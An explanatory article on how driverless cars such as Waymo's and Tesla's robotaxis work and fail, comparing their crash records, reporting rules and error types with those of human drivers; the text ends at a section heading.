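# How driverless cars fail differently from human drivers

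## What a driverless car does and how its work differs from a human driver's

In a driverless car, software and sensors do all of a driver's work, including watching the road, steering, braking and choosing when to go. Official papers call the combination an automated driving system (ADS), and "driving system" is the shorter name. Most driverless cars on public roads are robotaxis, which passengers book through an app and which arrive with nobody at the wheel. Waymo, the largest American operator, began as a Google project in 2009 and opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020.

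Driving systems and people both crash and break traffic rules, but often for different reasons. A driving system does not get drunk, fall asleep or get distracted by a phone. However, it can stop at a scene that any adult would understand at a glance, and a fault in its software is present in every car that runs the same version. The early record favours driving systems on crash frequency. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, put Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes 68% below that of human drivers in the same places. Police-reportable crashes are those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police.

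SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades automation from Level 0, where a person does all the driving, to Level 5, where the car would drive itself on every road and in all conditions. No car has reached Level 5. Driver-assistance systems such as Ford's BlueCruise are Level 2: they steer and control speed, but a person must watch the road at all times and be ready to take over. A Level 3 car drives itself in set conditions, but a person in the driver's seat must take over on request. A Level 4 car does all the driving within set places and conditions and handles its own failures, so nobody in the car needs to be ready to take over.

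A comparison with human drivers makes most sense at Level 4, where no supervisor is in the car to correct the driving system's errors. A Level 2 crash usually has two causes, the software's mistake and the supervisor's failure to catch it. IIHS notes that the monotony of supervising tires people and that many trust the technology too much.

### A pedestrian at the kerb

Suppose a car is travelling at 25 mph along a city street, and a man stands at the kerb some way ahead, looking at his phone. There is no crossing, and he may or may not step into the road.

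The driving system first senses the car's surroundings. Cameras supply colour and shape, which the system needs to read traffic lights, brake lights and hand signals. Lidar, a laser scanner, measures the distance to whatever its pulses hit and works in the dark. Radar measures how fast things are approaching and works better than cameras or lidar in rain and fog. Waymo's cars use all three, while Tesla's rely on cameras. Many systems also compare sensor data with a stored map to work out the car's position within its lane.

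Detection turns those measurements into a list of objects. The software estimates the man's position, size, speed and heading, and attaches a label with a score, perhaps "pedestrian, 0.97". It repeats this many times a second and links the results, so that it treats him as the same person from one moment to the next and keeps a record of his movement.

In the next stage, prediction, the software produces several possible paths for each nearby road user over the following few seconds and gives each path a probability. For the man with the phone, it might put 85% on standing still, 10% on stepping into the road and 5% on walking along the pavement (the numbers are invented). The planning stage then compares many possible paths and speeds for the car. It scores each one against the predicted movements of everybody else, and for legality, comfort and progress. The controls then carry out the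 best one. A 10% chance of a person in the road is far too high to ignore, so a sensible plan is to slow down early and move slightly away from the kerb.

Some simple mechanics shows why early easing matters so much. The distance a car needs to stop is

d = vt + v²/2a

where v is its speed, t the delay before the brakes bite and a the deceleration. At 25 mph v is about 11.2 metres per second, and hard braking on a dry road gives an a of about 7 metres per second squared. Take a delay of 1.5 seconds for a driver whom the step surprises, and the car needs about 26 metres. With a delay of 0.3 seconds, a plausible value for a driving system, it needs about 12. If the man steps out 20 metres ahead, the surprised driver hits him at roughly 20 mph and the driving system stops with room to spare. At 15 mph the driving system would need only 5 metres.

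That comparison overstates the machine's advantage, because a good driver may not be surprised. A person has only one pair of eyes, which see sharply only in a small central patch, and cannot look left and right at once. But she has also been a pedestrian for most of her life. She sees that the man is absorbed in his phone, that the child beside him has just dropped a ball, or that he is waving to somebody across the road, and lifts her foot before anyone has moved. She can do this without having seen many similar situations. A driving system predicts from patterns in recorded and simulated driving, which can cover ordinary cases very well, but nobody can list all the odd ones in advance.

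The four steps above describe a modular design, in which each step is a separate program whose output engineers can read. If the car fails to slow, they can check whether the detector missed the man or the predictor misjudged what he would do. The weakness of this design is that information can be lost between modules. If the detector passes on only a box labeled "pedestrian", later modules cannot recover the fact that the man is looking down.

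The alternative is a single network, trained end to end, that takes in sensor data and outputs a path for the car. Training adjusts the whole network together, typically to match what human drivers did. Such a network may pick up cues that no engineer named, but its mistakes are harder to trace to a cause. If it learns only by imitation, it learns from drivers who speed and roll through stop signs.

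Operators in 2026 use a range of designs between these, and outsiders know about them mostly from the companies' own descriptions. Tesla is closest to the single network. According to TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla* (2026), the company credits its safety record to a neural network that processes camera images from all around the car. Waymo publicly describes an intermediate design, with large networks whose parts train together but still output explicit objects and predicted paths, plus a separate check on the planned path. The Chinese company WeRide sells carmakers a one-stage end-to-end system and reports over 100,000 deliveries in a stock exchange filing, *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止第三季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026). That product is for cars with a person at the wheel, so it is weak evidence about the company's robotaxis.

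Its rival Pony AI adds a second stage of training, reinforcement learning in simulation. Pony AI's *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026) describes how the software drives repeatedly through varied and complicated traffic scenes, and training strengthens the choices that turned out well. The company argues that the first stage builds basic skill, and that only the second can take the software beyond the limits of human driving data and teach it to handle rare dangers. The argument has some merit, since a simulator can create many near-collisions that would be too dangerous to stage on a street. How much this helps depends on whether the simulated pedestrians behave like real ones.

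### Where a car may drive, and what it does when it cannot go on

A driving licence lets a person drive on nearly every road in a country, in any weather and at any hour. A Level 4 car may drive only within its operating domain (officially its "operational design domain"), meaning the roads, speeds, weather and hours for which it is approved. Companies set these limits, and regulators can tighten them.

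These limits can expand or shrink. Within one week in October, Waymo expanded its coverage in Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the San Francisco Bay Area (Lambert, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*, 2026). In November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's taxis from the state's freeways, and Waymo then paused its freeway driving everywhere until it had resolved the safety issues (Los Angeles Times, *Zoox launches its first robotaxi rides in L.A. County*, 2026). Approval to drive in certain conditions also does not mean a company has much experience in them. Tesla counted 3.1 million driverless miles between 22 January and 18 October 2026, of which 862,000 were at night but only 113,000 in rain, according to TecnoAndroid.

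Sometimes a driverless car cannot continue its trip, for example because a sensor has failed or heavy rain has put conditions outside its operating domain. It must then reach a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state that keeps the risk of a crash low. Ideally, it pulls over to the kerb. It can also stop in its lane with the hazard lights on, which is safer than driving without being able to see but is not safe on every street.

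A driverless car can call on remote assistance, in which a person somewhere else answers a question or suggests a route while the driving system still does the driving. A crash or violation that follows may be caused by the software, the remote person, or both.

### Crashes, violations and failures that harm nobody

A crash involves contact, but how much contact counts has varied. Until it was amended in 2025, the US federal reporting order required companies to log even minor incidents. IIHS gives the example of a car that scrapes its underside while turning into a parking lot. A human driver would drive on without reporting that, so raw counts of "driverless crashes" are not comparable with police figures for human drivers.

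A traffic violation is a breach of the rules of the road, whether or not it causes a crash. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, describes a clear recent example in Austin, Texas. On the morning of 12 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody aboard was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car then sent a message to remote assistance asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Michigan answered no, and the car drove past the bus while the arms were still out. No crash followed.

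Five other passenger vehicles passed the same bus, four of them before the Waymo car did. The human drivers did no better than the Waymo car, and several did worse because they never stopped. The Waymo case differs because a recall can update the software across a fleet, whereas human drivers' habits cannot be changed that way. A month earlier, Waymo had told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) of a recall to update the software of 3,067 vehicles, after the regulator opened an inquiry into Waymo cars passing school buses. The NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it published its account in March 2026.

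According to TecnoAndroid, NHTSA is examining reports that Tesla's robotaxis broke speed limits near schools, again without a collision or injury.

Some failures harm nobody and may break no rule, and crash reports don't include them. A driverless car may brake for a plastic bag, queue behind a parked van as if the van were waiting in traffic, or sit at a green light until a remote worker intervenes. People make these mistakes too, but they usually recover within a few seconds. A stalled car can cause harm if it delays an ambulance in a narrow street.

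These categories only partly overlap. If another driver hits a stationary car from behind, that car has been in a crash but broke no rule. The Austin car broke a rule without crashing. A company could therefore improve in one category while getting worse in another.

### Who runs driverless cars, and where

Waymo is well ahead in the United States. UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities* reports that it operates in 15 markets and provides more than 500,000 paid rides a week, up from about 50,000 in May 2024. Its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a driver by the end of June 2026 and were adding about 50 million a quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). The fleet is unevenly spread. Bloomberg's estimates from the start of September, cited by Herger (2026) in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, put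 over 1,200 cars in the San Francisco area, over 900 in Los Angeles and over 500 in Phoenix, but about 100 in Dallas and only dozens in Denver. The news site Semafor, citing unnamed people familiar with the plans, reported that the company aims for 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 a year later, according to Stumpf (2026) in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*.

Tesla's service is newer and operates under tighter limits. It covers parts of six metropolitan areas, and UA.News' *Tesla names timeline for unsupervised FSD launch in the US* (2026) describes mostly low-speed routes that avoid highways. Tesla also offers rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, but with a safety driver in every car. The same article attributes this to California's rules, while Clubic's *Tesla repousse la conduite autonome non supervisée à 2027* (2026) attributes it to Tesla's unwillingness to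 give its data to the state regulator. Both explanations could be true, and Waymo does run without drivers in the same region. Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (2026) reports that the fleet in Austin, and since 19 November in Dallas, includes the Cybercab, a two-seater that passengers could not drive even in an emergency.

Amazon's Zoox also builds cars without a steering wheel. It serves the public in San Francisco and Las Vegas, and in November it began carrying employees and their friends and families in Santa Monica. Its Las Vegas cars stay in the tourist districts, and passengers there have been able to order one through Uber since 16 November (Infobae, *Uber permite pedir robotaxis de Amazon en Las Vegas sin costo extra*, 2026).

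The other large fleets belong to Chinese companies, which increasingly operate abroad. Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the search company Baidu, had reached 30 cities by October, according to Baidu (2026), though it is only testing its cars in London and Hong Kong. WeRide runs about 600 robotaxis in the Middle East. Pony AI serves a connected area of more than 1,000 square kilometres in Guangzhou, and in September it began fully driverless trial rides for invited passengers in Zagreb.

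| Operator | Latest figure for scale | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | about 4,000 cars | October 2026 | Stumpf |
| Pony AI | 2,768 robotaxis | 30 September 2026 | Pony AI |
| WeRide | over 2,300 robotaxis | 31 October 2026 | WeRide |
| Tesla | 739 active cars in Texas | 18 October 2026 | TecnoAndroid |
| Zoox | over 1 million riders in total | November 2026 | Los Angeles Times |
| Apollo Go | about 34 million autonomous km in a quarter | July to September 2026 | Baidu |

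The rows are not strictly comparable. A robotaxi fleet can include cars that still carry a safety operator, and Baidu counts "autonomous" kilometres, a broader category than driverless kilometres.

Driverless trips don't always have a passenger either. California's regulator counted a record 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides in the state in September 2026. Using the same data, Hubbard (2026) found in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that nearly half of the miles Waymo now drives in California carry no passenger. On those miles, as in Austin in January, nobody is in the car to notice when it misreads the street.

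## What the crash records show

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the study behind the 68% figure from IIHS, compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same four urban areas from 2021 to 2024. Per mile, other vehicles rear-ended Waymo cars about 40% less often than they rear-ended human-driven cars. These collisions still made up a larger share of Waymo's crashes, 20% compared with 11% for human drivers, because Waymo's rate of other crashes was even further below the human rate.

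Researchers need both crash counts and mileage to calculate a crash rate, but they can study the mix of crash types using crash records alone, even for companies that don't disclose their mileage.

### What companies must report

Most American data on driverless crashes comes from a legal order that NHTSA first issued in 2021. According to *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the web page that accompanies the data, the agency wants prompt notice of crashes so it can look for safety defects. It did not design the order to measure how safe driverless cars are.

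The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. Companies named in the order must report a crash on a public road if the driving system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it. A crash means any physical impact with another road user or with property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. A car that touched nothing still counts as involved if somebody alleges that its braking or steering contributed to a collision between others.

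The company must report a crash within five days if someone is killed or taken to hospital, an airbag deploys, a vehicle is towed, or a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist is hit. It must report other crashes monthly if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, or if its car was the only vehicle involved or struck another vehicle or object. Companies that fail to report face civil penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day.

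Before June 2025, crash records for driverless cars included even the slightest scrape. Waymo estimates that 41% of its reported collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph. Human drivers rarely call the police about such minor collisions, and often don't call about worse ones. Teoh and colleagues cite a federal estimate that police never heard of more than half of American crashes in 2019, including about a third of those that injured someone.

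A naive comparison makes Waymo's driverless cars seem to crash nearly twice as often as people. They account for 372 of the federal reports that Teoh and colleagues kept after cleaning the data. Over about 50 million miles, that is 7.4 crashes per million miles, while police records for the same areas show about 4.1 for human drivers.

NHTSA also warns that several reports can describe the same crash, and that companies need not disclose how many cars they run or how far those cars drive. A company with more reports than its rival may simply have many more cars on the road.

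### How often Waymo's cars crash

Teoh and colleagues dealt with the mismatch by reading the reports. They merged duplicates among 1,692 federal records, which left 977 incidents. They then cut these to 736 by dropping those that happened off public roads, those in which a person was driving, and those that were not really crashes, such as a car running over small debris.

The three authors asked whether each crash would have been police-reportable if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. Two of them had to agree, and all three discussed the remaining cases. They answered yes for 80 crashes and maybe for 79, and counted both groups. Of these 159 crashes, 64 involved a Waymo car with no driver.

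The data on human drivers come from police records in Arizona, California and Texas, which cover about 900,000 crash involvements over 222 billion miles. The comparison excludes freeways for both human drivers and Waymo's driverless cars, because the driverless cars did not use them during the years studied.

| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Rate ratio (95% interval) |
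|---|---|---|---|
| All police-reportable | 64 | 203 | 0.32 (0.25 to 0.40) |
| Car hits the one ahead | 2 | 22 | 0.09 (0.02 to 0.37) |
| Another car hits it from behind | 13 | 22 | 0.60 (0.35 to 1.03) |
| Side impact or angle | 23 | 59 | 0.39 (0.26 to 0.59) |
| Single vehicle | 4 | 27 | 0.15 (0.06 to 0.40) |
| Involves a pedestrian | 1 | 4.2 | 0.24 (0.03 to 1.69) |
| Involves a cyclist | 3 | 2.5 | 1.19 (0.38 to 3.69) |
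| Someone injured | 14 | 74 | 0.19 (0.11 to 0.32) |

The rate ratio is Waymo's crash rate divided by the human one, so 0.32 means 68% fewer crashes. The interval is the range of ratios that fit the data reasonably well, allowing for chance. The expected column is the number of crashes there would be over Waymo's 50 million miles at the human rate. The two rear-end rows cover crashes between two vehicles.

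Waymo's cars clearly run into the car ahead far less often than human drivers do. They are probably also hit from behind less often, but the interval reaches just past 1, so the data do not quite rule out that there is no difference. There are too few pedestrian and cyclist crashes to conclude much. Waymo had one pedestrian crash where a human fleet would have had four, which could be skill or luck, and its three cyclist crashes against an expected 2.5 are no evidence that it is worse.

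The result also varied by city. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, based on two crashes.

These results depend partly on the authors' judgement. If they had counted only the definite yeses, Waymo's rate would have been about 88% lower than people's. For the two rates to be equal, 139 of the 308 driverless Waymo crashes they coded as no would have to be yeses, which seems unlikely.

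They also checked their coding against mentions of police in the reports. Police were involved in 68% of the yes cases, 42% of the maybes and 16% of the noes, and they conclude that they probably overcounted, if anything. This is less clear than they suggest, since the noes are a large group and 16% of them is a lot of crashes. If the same shares hold for Waymo's driverless cars, police were involved in about 83 of their crashes rather than 64, and the reduction shrinks from 68% to about 59%.

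Waymo's own figures cover far more driving, about 271 million driverless miles. The company reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles against a human benchmark of 3.77, a reduction of 82%. Crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle are also down 82%, and crashes with a serious injury or a death are down 95%. Waymo's cars had seven injury crashes involving pedestrians, against 93 expected from the benchmark, and nine involving cyclists, against 65 expected. These differences are too large to be plausibly explained by chance.

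Waymo did this analysis itself, but it used methods from peer-reviewed papers by its own staff and publishes the files so that others can repeat the calculations. The benchmark favors Waymo in one respect, because it raises the human injury rate to account for unreported crashes. A stricter test compares Waymo's rate of 0.67, which includes any alleged injury, with the unadjusted 1.49 that Teoh and colleagues took from police records. Waymo's rate is still about 55% lower, although the periods and cities do not match exactly.

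### Why the record says little about deaths

None of the 736 crashes killed anyone, but fatal crashes are so rare that 50 million miles is too few to learn much from their absence.

In the police records that Teoh and colleagues used, human drivers were in 4,895 fatal crash involvements over 222 billion miles, or about 0.022 per million miles. Over Waymo's 50 million miles, drivers exactly as dangerous as people would therefore have had about 1.1. When rare events happen independently of each other, the chance of seeing none when the average is m is

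P(0) = e^(−m)

and for m = 1.1 this is 0.33. So even if Waymo had made no improvement at all, it had a one-in-three chance of a clean record. A fleet would have to drive about 136 million miles without a single fatal crash before that chance fell to 5%.

Waymo has now passed that distance, and at the same human rate its 271 million miles would bring about six fatal crashes. But the company does not publish a separate count of deaths, on the grounds that its mileage is still too small for a statistically significant result. It puts them in a combined category with serious injuries, which by its percentages holds about three crashes where the benchmark predicts 58. If nobody died in any of the three, luck would be a very poor explanation, since it would produce a clean record about one time in 400. If all three were fatal, a fleet no better than people would do that well or better about 15%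 of the time. (A few cases may be missing, because Waymo lists severity as unknown when it can't obtain the police report.)

Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its own software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about those situations, but a simulation of human crashes cannot reveal new kinds of fatal crash that only a driving system would cause.

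### The mix of crashes

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares the mix of crashes across all the companies that file federal reports with a national sample of police-reported crashes. It covers 828 crashes from 2021 to 2024, 576 of them with no driver aboard. Jang tried several definitions of a police-reportable crash and claimed a difference only where it held under every one.

Two differences between driverless and human crashes held up. Single-vehicle crashes, such as hitting a pole or running off the road, made up a smaller share of driverless crashes, between 0.19 and 0.56 times the human share. Crashes in which one car turns across another's path, typically by turning left in front of oncoming traffic, also made up a smaller share, between 0.23 and 0.46 times the human share.

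This is a single-author preprint in which a language model (Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6) read each narrative and chose the crash type. The model's choice matched the fields that the companies had filled in separately 74% of the time. The mismatches matter little for single-vehicle crashes, because the model labelled too many crashes that way and never missed one, so correcting it makes the difference larger. The finding on turns is weaker, because the federal form has no field that could check it and the difference disappeared in one of the cross-checks Jang ran without the language model.

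The narratives are also a problem because the companies write them. In 26 crashes, the damage showed that the driverless car had hit the other vehicle, but the model classified only seven of them that way from the narratives. Jang therefore used the damage fields instead of the model to work out which car hit which. In rear-end crashes, human drivers are in the front car as often as the rear car, as expected. Driverless cars were the rear car only about 12 times for every 100 times they were the front car.

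Other researchers agree about single-vehicle crashes. Andriola, Chitturi and colleagues (2026), in *Road User-Automated Vehicle Expectancies, Interactions, and Safety*, compared 555 Waymo and Cruise crashes with 39,270 human ones from cities in the western states. Only 6.6% of the driverless crashes involved a single vehicle, against 28.7% of the human ones. Most of the human single-vehicle crashes were cars running off the road, while most of the driverless ones were cars hitting the kerb or something lying on the road. These studies draw on overlapping reports, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if their data were independent.

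Andriola and colleagues also found that 68.5% of the driverless crashes happened at intersections, against 34.9% of the human ones. This difference doesn't show that intersections are much harder for driverless cars, as they concluded, because robotaxis drive mostly on city streets full of intersections and almost never run off the road, which raises the share of their crashes that happen at intersections. Waymo's per-mile data suggest the opposite. Its cars had 15 injury crashes between vehicles at intersections where the benchmark predicts 404, although Waymo counts a car hit from behind at a red light as a rear-end crash, not an intersection crash.

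The finding that driverless cars mostly get hit from behind goes back to a 2017 study by Favarò and colleagues of California's early reports on test cars. According to Jang's summary, in most of those crashes another vehicle rear-ended a test car that was stopped or nearly stopped. Palit, Kumarasamy and Osman (2025) point out in *Data-Driven Analysis of Crash Patterns in SAE Level 2 and Level 4* that the study covered only 26 crashes from one state.

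In the newer data, driverless cars are still far more often the car in front in rear-end crashes. These crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes (88 of about 183), compared with roughly a sixth in the human benchmark. However, among the crashes that Teoh and colleagues judged police-reportable, side impacts and angle crashes were more common than rear-end ones.

Standing still is also not unusual for a car that someone hits from behind. Jang found that 52% of driverless cars in rear-end crashes were stationary at the moment of impact, and so were 65% of human-driven ones. The contrast appears in other types of crash:

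| Type of crash | Driverless car stationary at impact | Human-driven car stationary at impact |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 52% | 65% |
| Sideswipe, same direction | 65% | 6% |
| One car turns into the other's path | 42% | 5% |
| Both going straight on crossing roads | 20% | 0.4% |

The driverless car probably often detects the coming collision and brakes to a halt while the other driver carries on, which would make the impact milder. But a car that stops in the middle of an intersection because it cannot determine what to do would produce the same numbers, and Jang's figures cannot distinguish the two cases.

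### Is the comparison fair?

Critics have raised several objections to the crash-rate comparisons, and some have more force than others.

Waymo's injury figures look better than they otherwise would because its cars sometimes crash with nobody aboard, whereas a human-driven car always has at least one person in it who could be hurt. Of Waymo's 64 police-reportable driverless crashes, 31 happened when the Waymo car was empty. Of those 31, 25 caused only property damage, compared with 18 of the 33 in which the car had passengers.

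Part of the reduction in injury crashes comes from driverless cars travelling empty. If Waymo's empty cars had carried passengers and caused injuries as often as its occupied ones did, Waymo would have had about 29 crashes with a known or possible injury instead of 21, against 85 expected at the human rate. The reduction would fall from about 75% to about 66%. Jang used a different measure, the share of crashes that injure someone, and found that empty cars explain about 42% of the gap between driverless and human crashes. Both adjustments are rough, because a car going to collect a passenger may use different streets from one carrying a passenger.

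Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone, including pedestrians and people in other cars, and that its airbags fire whether or not anyone is inside. Airbag crashes are down by about as much as injury crashes, so empty seats cannot be the main cause of the drop. The total crash rate does not depend on passengers either.

Empty miles also add traffic. Nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger, so it drives about two miles for each mile of passenger travel. If its injury crash rate is 82% lower per mile, it is about 64% lower per passenger mile. This doesn't adjust for the empty miles that human taxi drivers also cover.

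The difference in roads is a harder problem for the comparison. Nearly half of Waymo's police-reportable crashes happened on streets with a limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human ones, so the two groups were not driving in the same places. Slow streets have fewer severe crashes, which would make Waymo look safer. But the benchmark in Teoh and colleagues can also work against Waymo, because its San Francisco figure for humans includes Oakland and other surrounding areas, while Waymo's cars stayed roughly within the city, where streets are denser.

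Waymo weights the human crash rate towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most. In San Francisco, its benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues have 1.27. Waymo's allowance for unreported crashes explains some of that gap, but most of it must come from location and other choices of method, which is a reason to treat the exact percentages with caution. Waymo's own San Francisco rate of 0.67 is still about half the lower benchmark.

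Neither analysis adjusts for time of day. Waymo had 41% of its police-reportable crashes in the dark, compared with 27% for humans, but without mileage by hour, nobody can tell whether that reflects higher risk or just more driving at night. Neither analysis covers snow or freeways. Waymo leaves out freeways because it has driven too few miles on them.

Another objection is that the human average includes drunk, tired, distracted and reckless drivers, so a driving system could beat it and still be worse than a sober, attentive person. Teoh and colleagues accept the point and say that a lower crash rate than humans does not by itself make a driverless fleet "safe". Waymo replies that its cars replace the average driver, and that no one records how many miles sober, attentive people drive.

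The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of recent cars with better safety equipment. Both groups include drunk drivers, but the size of the gap offers some reassurance. To match Waymo's total crash rate in Teoh and colleagues, careful drivers would have to crash less than a third as often as the average driver, and nobody has measured whether they do.

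### What is known of the other operators

All the rates above come from Waymo, because during the study period no other operator published the mileage needed to calculate a rate. The little evidence available does not support applying Waymo's rates to the rest of the industry.

Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, stopped its driverless service in October 2023 after a crash in San Francisco. Teoh and colleagues judged 50 of its reported crashes, or 35%, to be police-reportable, compared with 18% of Waymo's. They also thought Cruise's car was the likely main contributor in 22% of its driverless cases, compared with 16% for Waymo, though the difference is small and based on few cases. Zoox had ten police-reportable crashes. These counts cannot be converted into crash rates without mileage, and Teoh and colleagues ask NHTSA to require companies to report it by month and place. The American reporting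 order also does not cover the fleets that Chinese companies run at home and abroad.

Tesla has begun to publish some mileage. In July 2026, it claimed "zero notable incidents" over 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles (Compton, 2026). The federal order does not use the term "notable." Even if it means injury crashes, human drivers would average about 0.6 police-reported injury crashes over that distance, so a typical group of them would more likely than not have had none either.

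By mid-October the distance had grown to 3.11 million miles, still with no injuries by Tesla's count. AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* notes that this leaves out miles with a safety monitor aboard. Over the same distance, human drivers would be expected to have about 4.6 injury crashes, and the chance of their having none is around 1%. That is some evidence that Tesla's cars do better than average drivers, but it is weaker than it looks because the miles were mostly on slow streets and the injury count is Tesla's own. It also doesn't show that Tesla is at least as safe as Waymo, because a fleet with exactly Waymo's injury rate would have about a one-in-eight chance of the same record.

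The federal file held 43 reports on Tesla's robotaxis when AutoGuide examined it. The median speed just before the crash was 1 mph, and the highest was 29 mph, according to UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight crashes in the US in two months*. Dividing 43 by 3.11 million miles would not give a valid crash rate, because some of those cars had a monitor aboard and the reports go back to 2025.

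Some of the recorded crashes happened after a remote employee had taken over from the software. UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control* describes such crashes, including one in Austin in July 2025 in which the employee drove the car over a kerb and into a metal fence at 8 mph. The federal file still counts that as a crash of an automated vehicle.

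## The errors people make and the errors driving systems make

Waymo's cars rarely run into the car ahead or leave the road, both of which human drivers often do. They also stop where a person would drive on. The errors that come before a crash help explain these differences.

### Five kinds of human error

In *What humanlike errors do autonomous vehicles need to avoid to maximize safety?* (2020), Mueller, Cicchino and Zuby of IIHS sorted the driver errors in more than 5,000 American crashes into five classes. The examples in the table come mostly from the institute's summary of the study, *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020).

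| Class of error | Examples | Share of all crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Failing to perceive | distraction, a blocked view, noticing a hazard too late | 23% with no other class of error |
| Impairment | alcohol, drugs, a medical problem, falling asleep | 10% |
| Misjudging | a wrong guess about a gap, a speed or what somebody will do | 17% |
| Choosing to take risks | speeding, following too closely, illegal manoeuvres | 41% |
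| Poor control | the wrong evasive manoeuvre, overcorrecting | 23% |

The last three rows overlap because one crash can involve several errors. For example, a crash in which a driver speeds towards a junction and misjudges an oncoming car's distance belongs in two of them.

Most of these errors are lapses or choices by people who know how to drive. Drunk drivers drive well enough when sober, and speeding drivers usually know the limit.

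### What the 94% figure measures

Advocates of driverless cars often claim that human error causes over 90% of crashes. The number comes from NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated in the National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey* (2015), a two-page summary of a federal survey that ran from 2005 to 2007. Investigators went to the scenes of 5,470 crashes, which were weighted to represent about 2.2 million nationwide. The survey included only crashes in which at least one light passenger vehicle needed towing, so it left out minor scrapes.

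For each crash, the investigators normally recorded one "critical reason", meaning the immediate reason for the event that led to the impact, often the last failure in a chain. They assigned it to a driver in 94% of crashes, a vehicle in 2%, and the road or weather in 2%. It was unknown in the rest. NHTSA wrote in the same summary that the critical reason should not be read as the cause of the crash or as a finding of fault.

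Suppose a driver takes an unlit bend at 45 mph on a worn surface and slides off the road. The investigator records a driver error, "too fast for the curve", but better lighting, fresh asphalt or a gentler bend might each have prevented the crash. Because causes overlap, the shares of crashes that better drivers, better roads and better cars could prevent can add up to far more than 100%.

The 2% figure for vehicles is also shaky because investigators only inspected the cars from the outside. They found mostly worn tyres and bad brakes, and could easily have missed faults inside. A Maine resident nevertheless cited the figures to the state legislature as evidence against vehicle safety inspections.

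The survey also can't show what a driving system would have done in the driver's place. A system that took the bend at 45 mph would probably have slid off the road too.

### How many crashes better sensing would prevent

Mueller and her colleagues estimated how many of these crashes would disappear if every car drove itself. They assumed that driving systems would perceive hazards better than people and could not be drunk, ill or asleep. This removes the 23% of crashes in which the only errors were failures of perception and the 10% in which a driver was impaired, for a total of 33%.

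Better sensing may prevent fewer crashes than NHTSA's summary seems to suggest. The summary classes 41% of the drivers' critical reasons as recognition failures, but many of those crashes also involved another error, such as speeding, and the IIHS team did not assume that a better view of the road would make a car slow down.

The other 67% of crashes could still happen if driving systems made the same choices as people. Speeding contributed to 23% of all crashes and illegal manoeuvres to 15%. A company could program its cars never to speed or make illegal manoeuvres, but passengers in a hurry might prefer a competitor whose cars do.

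Partners for Automated Vehicle Education, a group of self-driving companies and researchers, objected that the study assumed driverless cars would avoid too few kinds of crashes. Fudzilla reported the group's claim that, on the same data, 72% of crashes would be avoidable if the cars also avoided those caused by speeding and breaking traffic laws. Jessica Cicchino, one of the study's three authors, made a similar point in Transport Topics, saying that more crashes would be prevented if the cars obeyed every traffic law, including speed limits.

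Both figures are conditional estimates, not forecasts. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than its human benchmark, a larger reduction than either estimate, although its roads and crash severity differ from the survey's. Better sensing alone is unlikely to explain a reduction that large, so Waymo's cars presumably also avoid many of the risks that people choose to take.

The larger omission is that neither estimate includes crashes that a person would not have had. Both start from human crashes and subtract some, assuming that the sensors work perfectly and the software never malfunctions.

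### Four kinds of machine error

A driving system can give something the wrong label, such as "vehicle" for a person pushing a loaded trolley. This matters because later stages of the software often use the label to predict how the thing will move.

Driving software can also label a road user correctly but mispredict what they will do, such as when it predicts that a pedestrian will wait and she is about to run for a bus.

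In other cases the software detects and predicts well enough but prioritizes the wrong goal. Engineers set the balance between safety, comfort, progress and avoiding unnecessary braking, directly or through training, and they can set it badly.

The software may also have no category that fits the scene. A system that learned about people from upright figures on pavements and crossings may have none for a person lying under the car. It then has to treat the scene as something it does have a category for.

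Unlike human lapses, these errors are usually repeatable. A driver who misses a cyclist today will probably notice him tomorrow, while software that gets the same sensor data again will very probably fail the same way. Two well-documented crashes each involved all four kinds of error.

### Tempe, 2018

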